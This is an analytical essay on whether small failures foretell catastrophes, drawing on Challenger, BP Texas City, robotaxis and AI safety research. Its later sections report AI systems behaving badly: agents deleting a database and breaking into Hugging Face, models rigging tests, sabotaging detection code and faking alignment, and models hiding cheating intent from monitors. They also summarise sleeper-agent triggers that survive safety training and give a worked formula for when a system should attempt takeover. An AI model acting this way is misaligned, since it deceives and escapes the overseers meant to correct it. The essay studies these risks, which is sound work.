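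Repeated near misses can also lead to normalization of deviance, a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas without being damaged by it. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found gas damage on the seals. They ran tests and decided the damage was within a safe margin, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. By 1985 damaged seals were common. On the eve of a very cold launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay, but managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

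Vaughan found that most of the managers had followed the rules, which makes her account more troubling than a story of recklessness. NASA recorded the damage, analysed it and discussed it in formal reviews, so it met the requirements of premise 2 rather well. Its 24 completed missions, like the wholesaler's month of perfect invoices, proved less than they seemed to, since they were reasonably consistent with a risk of disaster as high as about 12% per flight. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) sees the same neglect of early warning signals in another disaster. He proposes an "incident learning system" that goes beyond collecting reports of near misses and treats the handling of incidents as a continuous process of improvement.

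### When disasters change policy

Regulators don't usually see a firm's near misses, and they need political support to impose costs. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events got policymakers' attention, but whether new policy followed depended a good deal on whether organised groups had proposals ready. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Repeated hurricanes produced no comparable change, partly because hurricane experts were less organised than earthquake experts.

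The atomic bomb opened a similar opportunity, which Hatz describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed as the Cold War set in.

Rejected invoices will never be focusing events, but the railroads Dahlin and Baum studied suggest that small failures can change rules without public alarm. This requires an agency that keeps records of many ordinary accidents and has the power to regulate the patterns it finds.

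Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that even a very large warning would probably not change much. His example was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to press for a ban on this research, as practice for the harder problem of AI. The research relied heavily on public money and had no commercial lobby comparable to the AI industry's, so it should have been easier to stop. No ban followed, and he reasoned that if governments could not ban this research after a pandemic, they would not stop AI after a smaller shock.

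One reply is that scientists have not established that the pandemic came from a laboratory, and a government that believed it came from a market would have learned nothing from it about gain-of-function research. On this view, COVID-19 was a test of whether governments respond to a disaster with a disputed cause. Many AI incidents will also have disputed causes, so even if the reply is right, the hope of good warning shots holds only for events that people can trace.

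In 2014 staff at an American government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up at another. Nobody died. That October the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza and two other viruses, citing recent safety incidents at its own laboratories. So two small, clearly attributable failures led within months to the response Soares expected from a catastrophe. But the pause covered only federal funding, and the government lifted it in 2017 in favour of case-by-case review.

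In May 2025 a new administration again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. By then, the White House was openly blaming a laboratory for the pandemic. The five-year delay fits Birkland's findings fairly well, since the proposal already existed but had to wait until its advocates were in power. It gives little support to premise 5, which requires lessons to arrive in time.

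### Driverless taxis

Crash reports from driverless taxis are the closest thing AI has to aviation's record of accidents. Companies launched the taxis in mapped areas of a few cities and expanded with permission from regulators. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control at the last moment. Companies originally had to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it and update the report ten days later. Since June 2025 the first report has been due within five days. Companies report minor crashes of driverless cars monthly.

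One company soon left out the most important fact about a crash when it reported the crash under the order. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, a safety feature designed for side impacts. The car dragged her about six metres, and she was seriously injured.

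Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA didn't mention it. In meetings with officials, Cruise tried to show the full video but had connection problems, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide that week, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software behaves after a crash.

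Cruise therefore learned the engineering lesson in about five weeks, but the lesson about honesty took a year. A law firm that Cruise hired published a critical report in January 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September, and in November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. The public still got the facts because there was video, more than one agency was asking, and one of those agencies could take the cars off the road.

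Waymo, Google's sister company, has had smaller failures and more of them. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix minutes apart because the software misjudged how a truck would move when towed at an angle. Waymo had updated its fleet by mid-January. A second fault took far longer to fix. Since 2022, its cars had been bumping into chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, Waymo finished updating the software in December, and it formally recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025.

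The third case shows why companies need to check whether a fix has worked. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's buses carry cameras that film such violations, and the school district counted about 20 by early December. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. The district reported further violations after the update and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined. In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation. Without the cameras, Waymo could easily have believed that the November update had worked.

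Most companies that use AI in the office lack the conditions that made these failures useful:

| Condition | Airlines | Driverless taxis | Typical enterprise AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the failure | Usually | Usually, often on video | Rarely |
| Someone must report it | Accidents and serious incidents | Crashes | Seldom |
| Reporters have protection | Yes, for unintentional errors | No comparable system | No comparable system |
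| An independent body investigates | Yes | In some cases | No |
| A regulator can halt use | Yes | Yes | Only in some sectors |
| Failures can be divided by use | Departures and hours flown | Miles driven | Only inside the firm or vendor |

Banks and hospitals are better placed than the table suggests, because they already answer to regulators who can demand records. A wholesaler's invoice agent has no such oversight, and it has no equivalent of the school-bus camera, which is owned by someone with no stake in the product and keeps recording failures after the vendor announces a fix.

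Responsibility is also more divided in enterprise AI. Waymo designs the driving software, runs the fleet and can update every car, so it is clear who must act. When an office agent fails, several suppliers may be able to blame one another, as in the PocketOS case. Enterprise software is easier to fix than aircraft because a vendor can send a correction to every customer overnight, as Railway showed. But customers set many of the permissions themselves, and a finance director won't learn from a vendor's update that she has raised a payment limit too soon.

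## Whether small failures resemble catastrophic ones

Waymo could learn from cars that drove past stopped school buses because that failure has the same cause as a much worse one, hitting a child. Premise 4 is that small AI failures generally share causes with catastrophic ones. Workplace safety specialists have argued over a similar claim for decades, and their experience suggests that it is true of some small failures and badly wrong about others.

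### The accident triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a study of accidents at about 1,500 organisations. He concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, as The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* explains. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers inferred that reducing the accidents at the bottom would also reduce deaths.

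Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, distinguishes the descriptive claim that severe injuries are rarer than mild ones from the predictive claim that if less serious injuries fall, more serious ones will fall in proportion. The descriptive claim holds up well, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds a form of the pyramid in most countries' statistics. Premise 4 depends on something like the predictive claim, which doesn't follow from the descriptive one.

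A hypothetical factory has 300 minor accidents a year. Of these, 290 are slips and strains that could never kill anyone, and ten are gas leaks, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a fatal explosion, so the factory can expect about one fatal explosion a year. Its manager puts down non-slip flooring and teaches people to lift properly, which halves the slips and strains. Minor accidents fall from 300 to 155, but the expected number of explosions does not change.

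In the late 1980s, Michael Taubitz, a safety director at General Motors, and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with the ones that caused sprains and strains. When they told senior management, Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier", he recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Marriott's *Triangular fallacy* finds few causal links, if any, between minor and major accidents, so effort spent on the minor ones takes attention away from the major ones. A safety trainer quoted in Safety+Health defends Heinrich and thinks the critics take him too literally and forget his larger point. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* quotes a passage from the 1980 edition of Heinrich's textbook, which other people revised after his death, warning that severe and minor injuries have different causes.

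The triangle does work for some accidents. If a crane drops a load, the cause is the same whether the load kills the person below, grazes him or misses him, and only luck determines which happens. The Campbell Institute, a safety research group, has proposed a revised triangle in which a slice running from bottom to top contains the incidents that could have become serious. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, incidents inside the slice have different root causes from those outside it, so a company should sort its near misses before drawing lessons from them.

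### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tower that should have held about two metres of liquid. By one o'clock it held 48 metres, while a badly calibrated instrument showed the level below three metres and falling. Twenty minutes later, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the engine of an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

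In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that they had a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. But the annual number of leaks of dangerous substances from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the explosion, found that BP recorded the leaks but didn't use the figure to manage the refinery. Bonuses depended largely on injury rates and finances. Until 2003, they also depended partly on whether managers had completed promised repairs to the refinery's safety systems. After BP dropped that measure from the bonus formula, the completion rate fell.

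The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), an outside group that BP set up at the board's urging, explained why the injury rate had misled people. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar conditions, which can destroy a whole unit. BP had improved personal safety and took this as a sign that it was managing process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paying less attention to rare catastrophic accidents.

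Other small failures at Texas City closely resembled the disaster, so the case doesn't defeat premise 4 as clearly as it seems to. In more than three quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range that its instrument could measure, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. The board called the fatal startup "more serious in degree but similar in kind". The same vent system had also released flammable vapour on eight earlier occasions. BP recorded five of these as environmental releases and left the other three out of its databases. It investigated two of the releases as safety incidents according to the board's final report, but three according to the board's announcement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007).

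So some of the refinery's small failures shared a cause with the explosion, but its managers were counting the ones that didn't. They also had many vaguer warnings. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion listed the risk that the site would kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The lesson did not spread well inside BP. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the CSB found that BP and the rig's operator had again concentrated on injury rates, and one of its investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The wider industry did better. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Report* reports that over two decades the recipients of its 26 recommendations from Texas City had satisfied all but one.

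A company that uses AI agents could easily repeat the mistake. The number of drafts the wholesaler's clerk rejects is like an injury rate, which is easy to count and worth reducing. The number of times the agent tried a password nobody had given it is more like the number of leaks. A better model will probably reduce the number of rejected drafts, and the finance director may then raise the payment limit without ever checking the password attempts.

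### Which AI failures carry over

AI failures differ greatly in how much their small versions reveal about their large ones.

| Kind of failure | Small version | Possible catastrophic version | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | An agent deletes a firm's database with a forgotten token | An agent with access to infrastructure shuts it down | Largely |
| Reward hacking | A coding agent rigs the tests on its own work | A system falsifies the evidence that people use to control it | Partly: the cause does, particular fixes may not |
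| Deliberate misuse | Fraud with AI-written emails | A pathogen designed with AI's help | Partly |
| Common-model failure | One firm's agent makes a payment error | Every firm with the same model fails at once | Only if someone compares firms |
| Behaviour that depends on opportunity | None, or good behaviour | A system seizes control once it can | Hardly |

When an agent has excess permissions, the same failure can be small or catastrophic depending on whose data it happens to reach. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database would have done the same to a hospital's if it had found a hospital's token. Tokens with narrow permissions and delayed deletions protect a hospital as well as a car-rental firm, but they are weaker against an agent capable enough to look for ways around them.

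Opportunities for reward hacking also increase as systems become more capable. The boat that circled for power-ups and a coding agent that edits its own tests both exploit a gap between the score and what people wanted, and more capable systems find gaps that weaker ones miss. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Closing one gap, such as by moving the boat's power-ups, teaches a developer little about where the next one is.

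In deliberate misuse, the method for getting past a model's safeguards can carry over from small harms to catastrophic ones. A trick that persuades a chatbot to write a phishing email might also persuade it to explain how to make a toxin. But banks see enough attempted frauds to improve their defences by trial and error, and nobody can do that with engineered pandemics. Cautious enterprise adoption adds little evidence about either kind of misuse, because criminals can use public chatbots whether or not companies have adopted AI.

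Failures caused by a shared model are hard to recognize from inside one firm. Suppose each of 5,000 wholesalers has a one in a thousand chance of a serious payment failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about five firms fail each day, with little effect on the economy. If they all come from faulty updates to a shared model, all 5,000 firms fail together about once every 1,000 days. In both cases, each firm's own log shows about one failure every 1,000 days. Comparing dates across firms would reveal the difference, but only after the first shared failure. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

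### The argument that some failures give no warning

Premise 4 is weakest for behaviour that depends on opportunity. Evan Hubinger argued that deception would probably come without a warning shot. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave related reasons in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), as did Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has funded much of the field, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* on Cold Takes. Their arguments differ somewhat, but they fit together roughly as follows.

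1. Training gives a capable AI system aims that its developers did not intend.
2. The system can work out that its developers would change it or shut it down if they saw those aims, so it behaves well while they are in control.
3. Tests and everyday use therefore give the same results as they would for a system that really is safe.
4. When developers do catch bad behaviour and train against it, they partly remove the behaviour and partly make it harder to see.
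5. The system acts on its aims only when it expects to succeed, and its copies act at the same time.
6. After that, people can no longer correct the mistake.

Karnofsky defends the first step by pointing to how developers train AI. They reward answers that look right to them, so when they are confused about a question, they reward a wrong answer that they find convincing. Some of the training therefore teaches the system to tell people what they want to hear.

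King Lear chose which daughters would inherit his kingdom while he was still king, when they had every reason to flatter him. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars switched on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests and gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. Investigators could catch Volkswagen by testing its cars on real roads. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real chance to take power from people, which nobody can do safely.

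The third step is what Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals using drugs. Suppose a developer sees its models deceiving people, changes the training and then sees fewer cases. The models may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would be caught. The last possibility has some value, because a system that expects frequent audits will behave well under them. A wholesaler that audits its agent every week could get years of honest work out of such a system, but its records would not show what the agent would do without the audits.

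Wentworth's argument for the fourth step does not assume any scheming. In his example, a software executive who wants fewer errors pays developers a bonus whenever their changes reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks clean while customers have the same problems as before, or worse ones. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model is trained to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly, has the same flaw. People systematically overlook some mistakes, and the training favours those mistakes. This happens even in weak models, so the argument for the fourth step does not depend on the second.

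He also describes dangers that never show up as failures. In one example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works perfectly and spreads around the world, and nobody asks whether it could also be a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run better but did fail slowly, and a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the damage to people's brains.

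The fifth step follows from Hubinger's prediction that most organisations will use copies of a few systems. If one copy is deceptive, the rest probably are too, and they can coordinate. The sixth step is the central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

### Replies to the argument

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, wrote that developers may well have to get the critical case right the first time, but can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He argued that weaker systems will go wrong in ways that researchers can study, and that researchers can also build small-scale models of the failures they fear. By the time a system could overpower humanity with some exotic technology, he wrote, earlier systems would either have overpowered humanity by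 more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research.

A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* raised a related objection to Hubinger. The commenter argued that there would be no warning only if AI systems as a group went suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a successful takeover. Any good reasons to expect individual systems to improve gradually would also apply to the group.

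Hubinger's side of the discussion answered that a takeover can be sudden even if everything else is gradual. Sailors planning a mutiny gradually grow angrier and better organised, but they strike once, when they think they can win. A failed attempt requires somebody to move too early. So a system's ability to judge its own chances matters, as well as its ability to take over and its ability to deceive.

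A simple calculation shows when an early move makes sense. Let $S$ be the value to the system of succeeding, $F$ the value of trying and failing, and $W$ the value of waiting. The system should act once its chance of success exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{W-F}{S-F}$$

Suppose $S$ is 100 and $F$ is zero. If the system expects its developer to replace it next month with a successor that has different aims, waiting might be worth only 30. It should then act as soon as it has a 30% chance of success. Such an attempt would fail seven times in 10, and a failure would give people an unmistakable warning. If its successor will probably share its aims, waiting might be worth 95, and the first attempt would fail only one time in 20.

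A warning is therefore possible even if systems are similar, but gradual progress doesn't guarantee one. Developers replace models every few months, which should make models more likely to try early, and a model that overrates its chances will try even earlier. But if each model inherits its predecessor's training methods and data, it may well inherit its aims too, which would give the predecessor less reason to act before it is replaced. Christiano's hope looks strongest if many developers build many different systems, and some of those systems are badly mistaken about what they can do.

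Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, disputes the first two steps. To deceive its developers for the sake of some later goal, a model needs long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation before it learns what the developers want. Wheaton thinks a model will usually learn what the developers want first, because its vast training text teaches it what people mean and want, while long-term goals are much harder to train. The argument about goals is reasonable, but the part about models not understanding their situation looks weaker now, because models often remark that they are being tested.

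In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, now at Anthropic, writes that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". He doesn't think that settles much, because the hard part is overseeing systems more capable than the people who check them, which developers have hardly had to do yet. Premise 4 treats good behaviour in today's limited jobs as evidence about future systems, but he sees it as mostly evidence about the easy part of alignment.

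MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, gives an example that helps neither side as much as it first appears to. It considers an AI system whose operators don't want it to find out that the Earth is round. As the system gets better at reasoning, it works out the truth from scattered hints. The system need not have been plotting against its operators, and researchers could probably demonstrate the effect in a small model today. But the ability to find inconvenient truths is hard to separate from the ability to reason, so operators could see the problem coming and still have no fix that leaves the system useful. In that case premise 4 would hold and premise 3 would fail.

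### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Since 2024, researchers have done what Christiano suggested and produced some of these failures on purpose. One result suggests that small faults can be more closely connected to serious ones than they look. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or AI.

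They then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. In an updated version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the most affected models gave misaligned answers up to half the time.

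The comparison models help to explain why. They were trained on the same flawed code, but the users in their training data had asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the misbehaviour came from what the code implied about its writer, rather than from the code itself. The model seems to have learned the bad character of a programmer who hides flaws from a trusting customer, as well as the code.

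This is good news for premise 4 in one way. A developer who notices that a model slips flaws into its code has a reason to look for something worse. But a company that adopts AI for one task may never look. Suppose the wholesaler trains a model on its own past correspondence, which includes a lot of misleading replies to suppliers about late payments. It would see the model write more misleading replies, and since it never asks the model about anything else, it would not see any broader change. (The example is speculative. All of Betley and colleagues' training data was bad, and the effect weakened when they used fewer distinct examples.)

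They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. This model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present, but almost never otherwise. Even a careful tester who didn't know about the marker would have found almost nothing wrong. Because the researchers planted the trigger, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training creates one, but it does show that a model can behave well nearly everywhere and badly under one condition.

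Anthropic then ran an experiment closer to real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's own coding exercises that they knew it could cheat on. In one trick, the program quits before the tests run and reports success. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour got worse, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways.

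When the model was asked to help with software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. When the researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned about half of the time. The researchers had chosen exercises they knew to be exploitable and had described the tricks beforehand, so these percentages don't show how often normal training goes wrong. But the study connects cheating on tests, a problem familiar to developers, to the kind of behaviour that worries Karnofsky.

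### When a correction leaves the cause in place

The same study contains the clearest case of a repair that hides a fault. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it standard RLHF training with ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, with tools and a longer task. A developer who relied on the conversational tests would have been misled, as BP's managers were by their injury rate.

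Another remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character. The remedy changes what the model learns from cheating, so the researchers would have discarded it if they had judged remedies by how much the model cheated.

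OpenAI found a similar effect when it used one model to monitor another. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. A second model caught about 95% of a set of cheating attempts when it could read that reasoning, against about 60% when it saw only the actions. The first model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat. When the researchers began to penalise it for such thoughts, cheating fell a little at first. After enough training, though, the model was still cheating but had stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor was no longer useful.

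In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. They then took a model with a similar hidden behaviour, searched for prompts that set it off, and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behaved well otherwise, so deliberate tests for the bad behaviour no longer revealed it.

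These are all developers' experiments, but a company with an agent makes the same choice on a smaller scale. If the clerk finds a wrong supplier name in a draft, the quick fix is to add a line about supplier names to the agent's instructions. But if the agent got the name wrong because it guesses whenever a scan is hard to read, it will keep guessing dates and amounts, where the clerk is less likely to notice. The finance director can check by giving the agent deliberately blurred invoices and seeing what it does with every field. Waymo would have needed to test its school-bus fix the same way.

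Failures may not always stay hidden. OpenAI researchers who studied emergent misalignment in 2025 traced it to a pattern inside the model that they associated with morally dubious characters, and that pattern could strengthen before the model misbehaved in their tests. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to correct an affected model. If this kind of inspection becomes reliable, it would give a warning that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, which is the only kind that Karnofsky's argument leaves open. It is still a research method, and a wholesaler that rents access to a model over the internet can't use it.

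### Models that recognise a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, to train deception out of two OpenAI models. The researchers taught the models principles against covert behaviour, such as hiding information that a user would want, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in the stronger model, o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

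The improvement is hard to interpret because the models sometimes reasoned about being tested (evaluation awareness), and did so more after this training. In one training run, the share of cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether these remarks affected behavior. Covert actions became more common when they removed the remarks and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement therefore came from models thinking they were being tested.

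It is uncertain how much of the fall in measured misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4% came from models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves at a fixed rate when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators measure 98% of its true rate. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure 79.4%. Its apparent misbehaviour falls by about a fifth, although it behaves no better in situations it takes to be real. That is a serious error for anyone tracking progress between models, but it is much too small to explain a thirtyfold fall, so the anti-scheming training probably did some real good. The calculation counts only models that wrote down their suspicion, so it understates the problem if others suspected a test without saying so.

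Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, strengthens one part of the case for using AI in real but limited work. A model has no reason to treat a wholesaler's real invoices as a test. In 2026, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed, and only use reveals problems of this kind. But a system that misbehaves only when it has something to gain would process invoices honestly, producing the same clean record as it would on a test it recognised.

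### Forecasting rare behaviour

Another approach is to estimate from a small test what will happen at a scale that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a failure, because counting failures reveals little when a test produces none.

They call this a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Developers can often calculate very small values directly, since a language model assigns a probability to any text it could write. A model might therefore pass a thousand tests without a single bad answer and still reveal that one prompt had a one in a million chance of producing one. Most of the risk at large scale comes from the worst few prompts, so Jones and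 colleagues study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. For each prompt with probability $p$ they compute a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among a much larger number of prompts.

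Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a chance $p$ of one in a million of producing the dangerous answer, and the line implies a chance of one in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its previous value. Because the line is straight, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

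| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces the answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

Someone who sends the worst prompt in a million would need only about 60 attempts, on average, to get the harmful answer. The original test would not have produced a single bad response. Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples for several behaviours, including giving dangerous chemical instructions and making power-seeking choices. The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test used, and most came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

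This supports premise 4 for a large class of failures. If a behaviour gets steadily more likely as prompts get more unusual, a small trial provides information about the catastrophic case even when nothing goes wrong in the trial. A developer could use the method before release, and a vendor with many customers could perhaps use it on their traffic. It also makes slow adoption less wasteful than a simple count of failures implies.

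The method depends on two conditions, and the most worrying failures violate both. Testers have to know which behaviour they are looking for, and Wentworth's fusion generator shows that they may not. The test prompts also have to come from the same kind of situation as later prompts. If a model misbehaves only when it has a real chance to gain control of its own computers, and the test contains no such chance, the worst prompts in the sample will reveal some other fault, and the straight line will forecast that fault instead. Researchers can add staged opportunities to the test, such as a password left in a file or an unwatched server, but these have to fool a model that already suspects a test in a fifth of cases.

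## Capabilities that advance inside laboratories while adoption lags

When Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, the company polled 130 employees in March about how much more they produced with it. Firms therefore learned from one of that spring's best-known enterprise failures about a model that its developer had already surpassed.

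Premise 5 is that people will learn from small failures before AI can cause a catastrophe. How quickly wholesalers and hospitals adopt AI affects when that learning happens. It has much less influence on when a dangerous capability appears, because such a capability will probably emerge first inside a laboratory.

### Use inside the laboratory

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, often before or without public release. OpenAI had deployed its long-running model internally when it suspended access to it. Staff may use a new model to write code, run experiments or test other models, so it can have more direct access to the company's training code and computers than any customer's agent does.

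Safety testing has mostly focused on public release. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, objects to this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the consumer. But an AI model can act as soon as its developer gives it tools, whether or not anyone has bought it.

Internal use creates two dangers even if a model is never released to customers. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training data, or with the tests meant to catch such tampering. A few people at the company could also gain a powerful capability that nobody outside knows about.

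But internal use also produces a great deal of evidence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. A fault that strikes once in a million decisions would have appeared about a thousand times. The wholesaler, with 2,000 invoices a month, would wait more than forty years to see a fault that affects one invoice in a million. (A decision is a much smaller unit of work than an invoice, so the comparison is rough.)

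Learning by doing therefore happens on a large scale inside the laboratory even if other companies adopt AI slowly. This supports premise 5 only if the developer interprets the failures correctly and people who could restrain the developer hear about them.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 decisions in August. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Most companies publish less than this about their agents, but these figures don't show what the blocked agents were trying to do or how much the monitors missed. A fall in blocked actions wouldn't prove that the agents had improved, because they might only have become better at hiding bad behavior, which Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem.

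METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that gave outsiders a closer look inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

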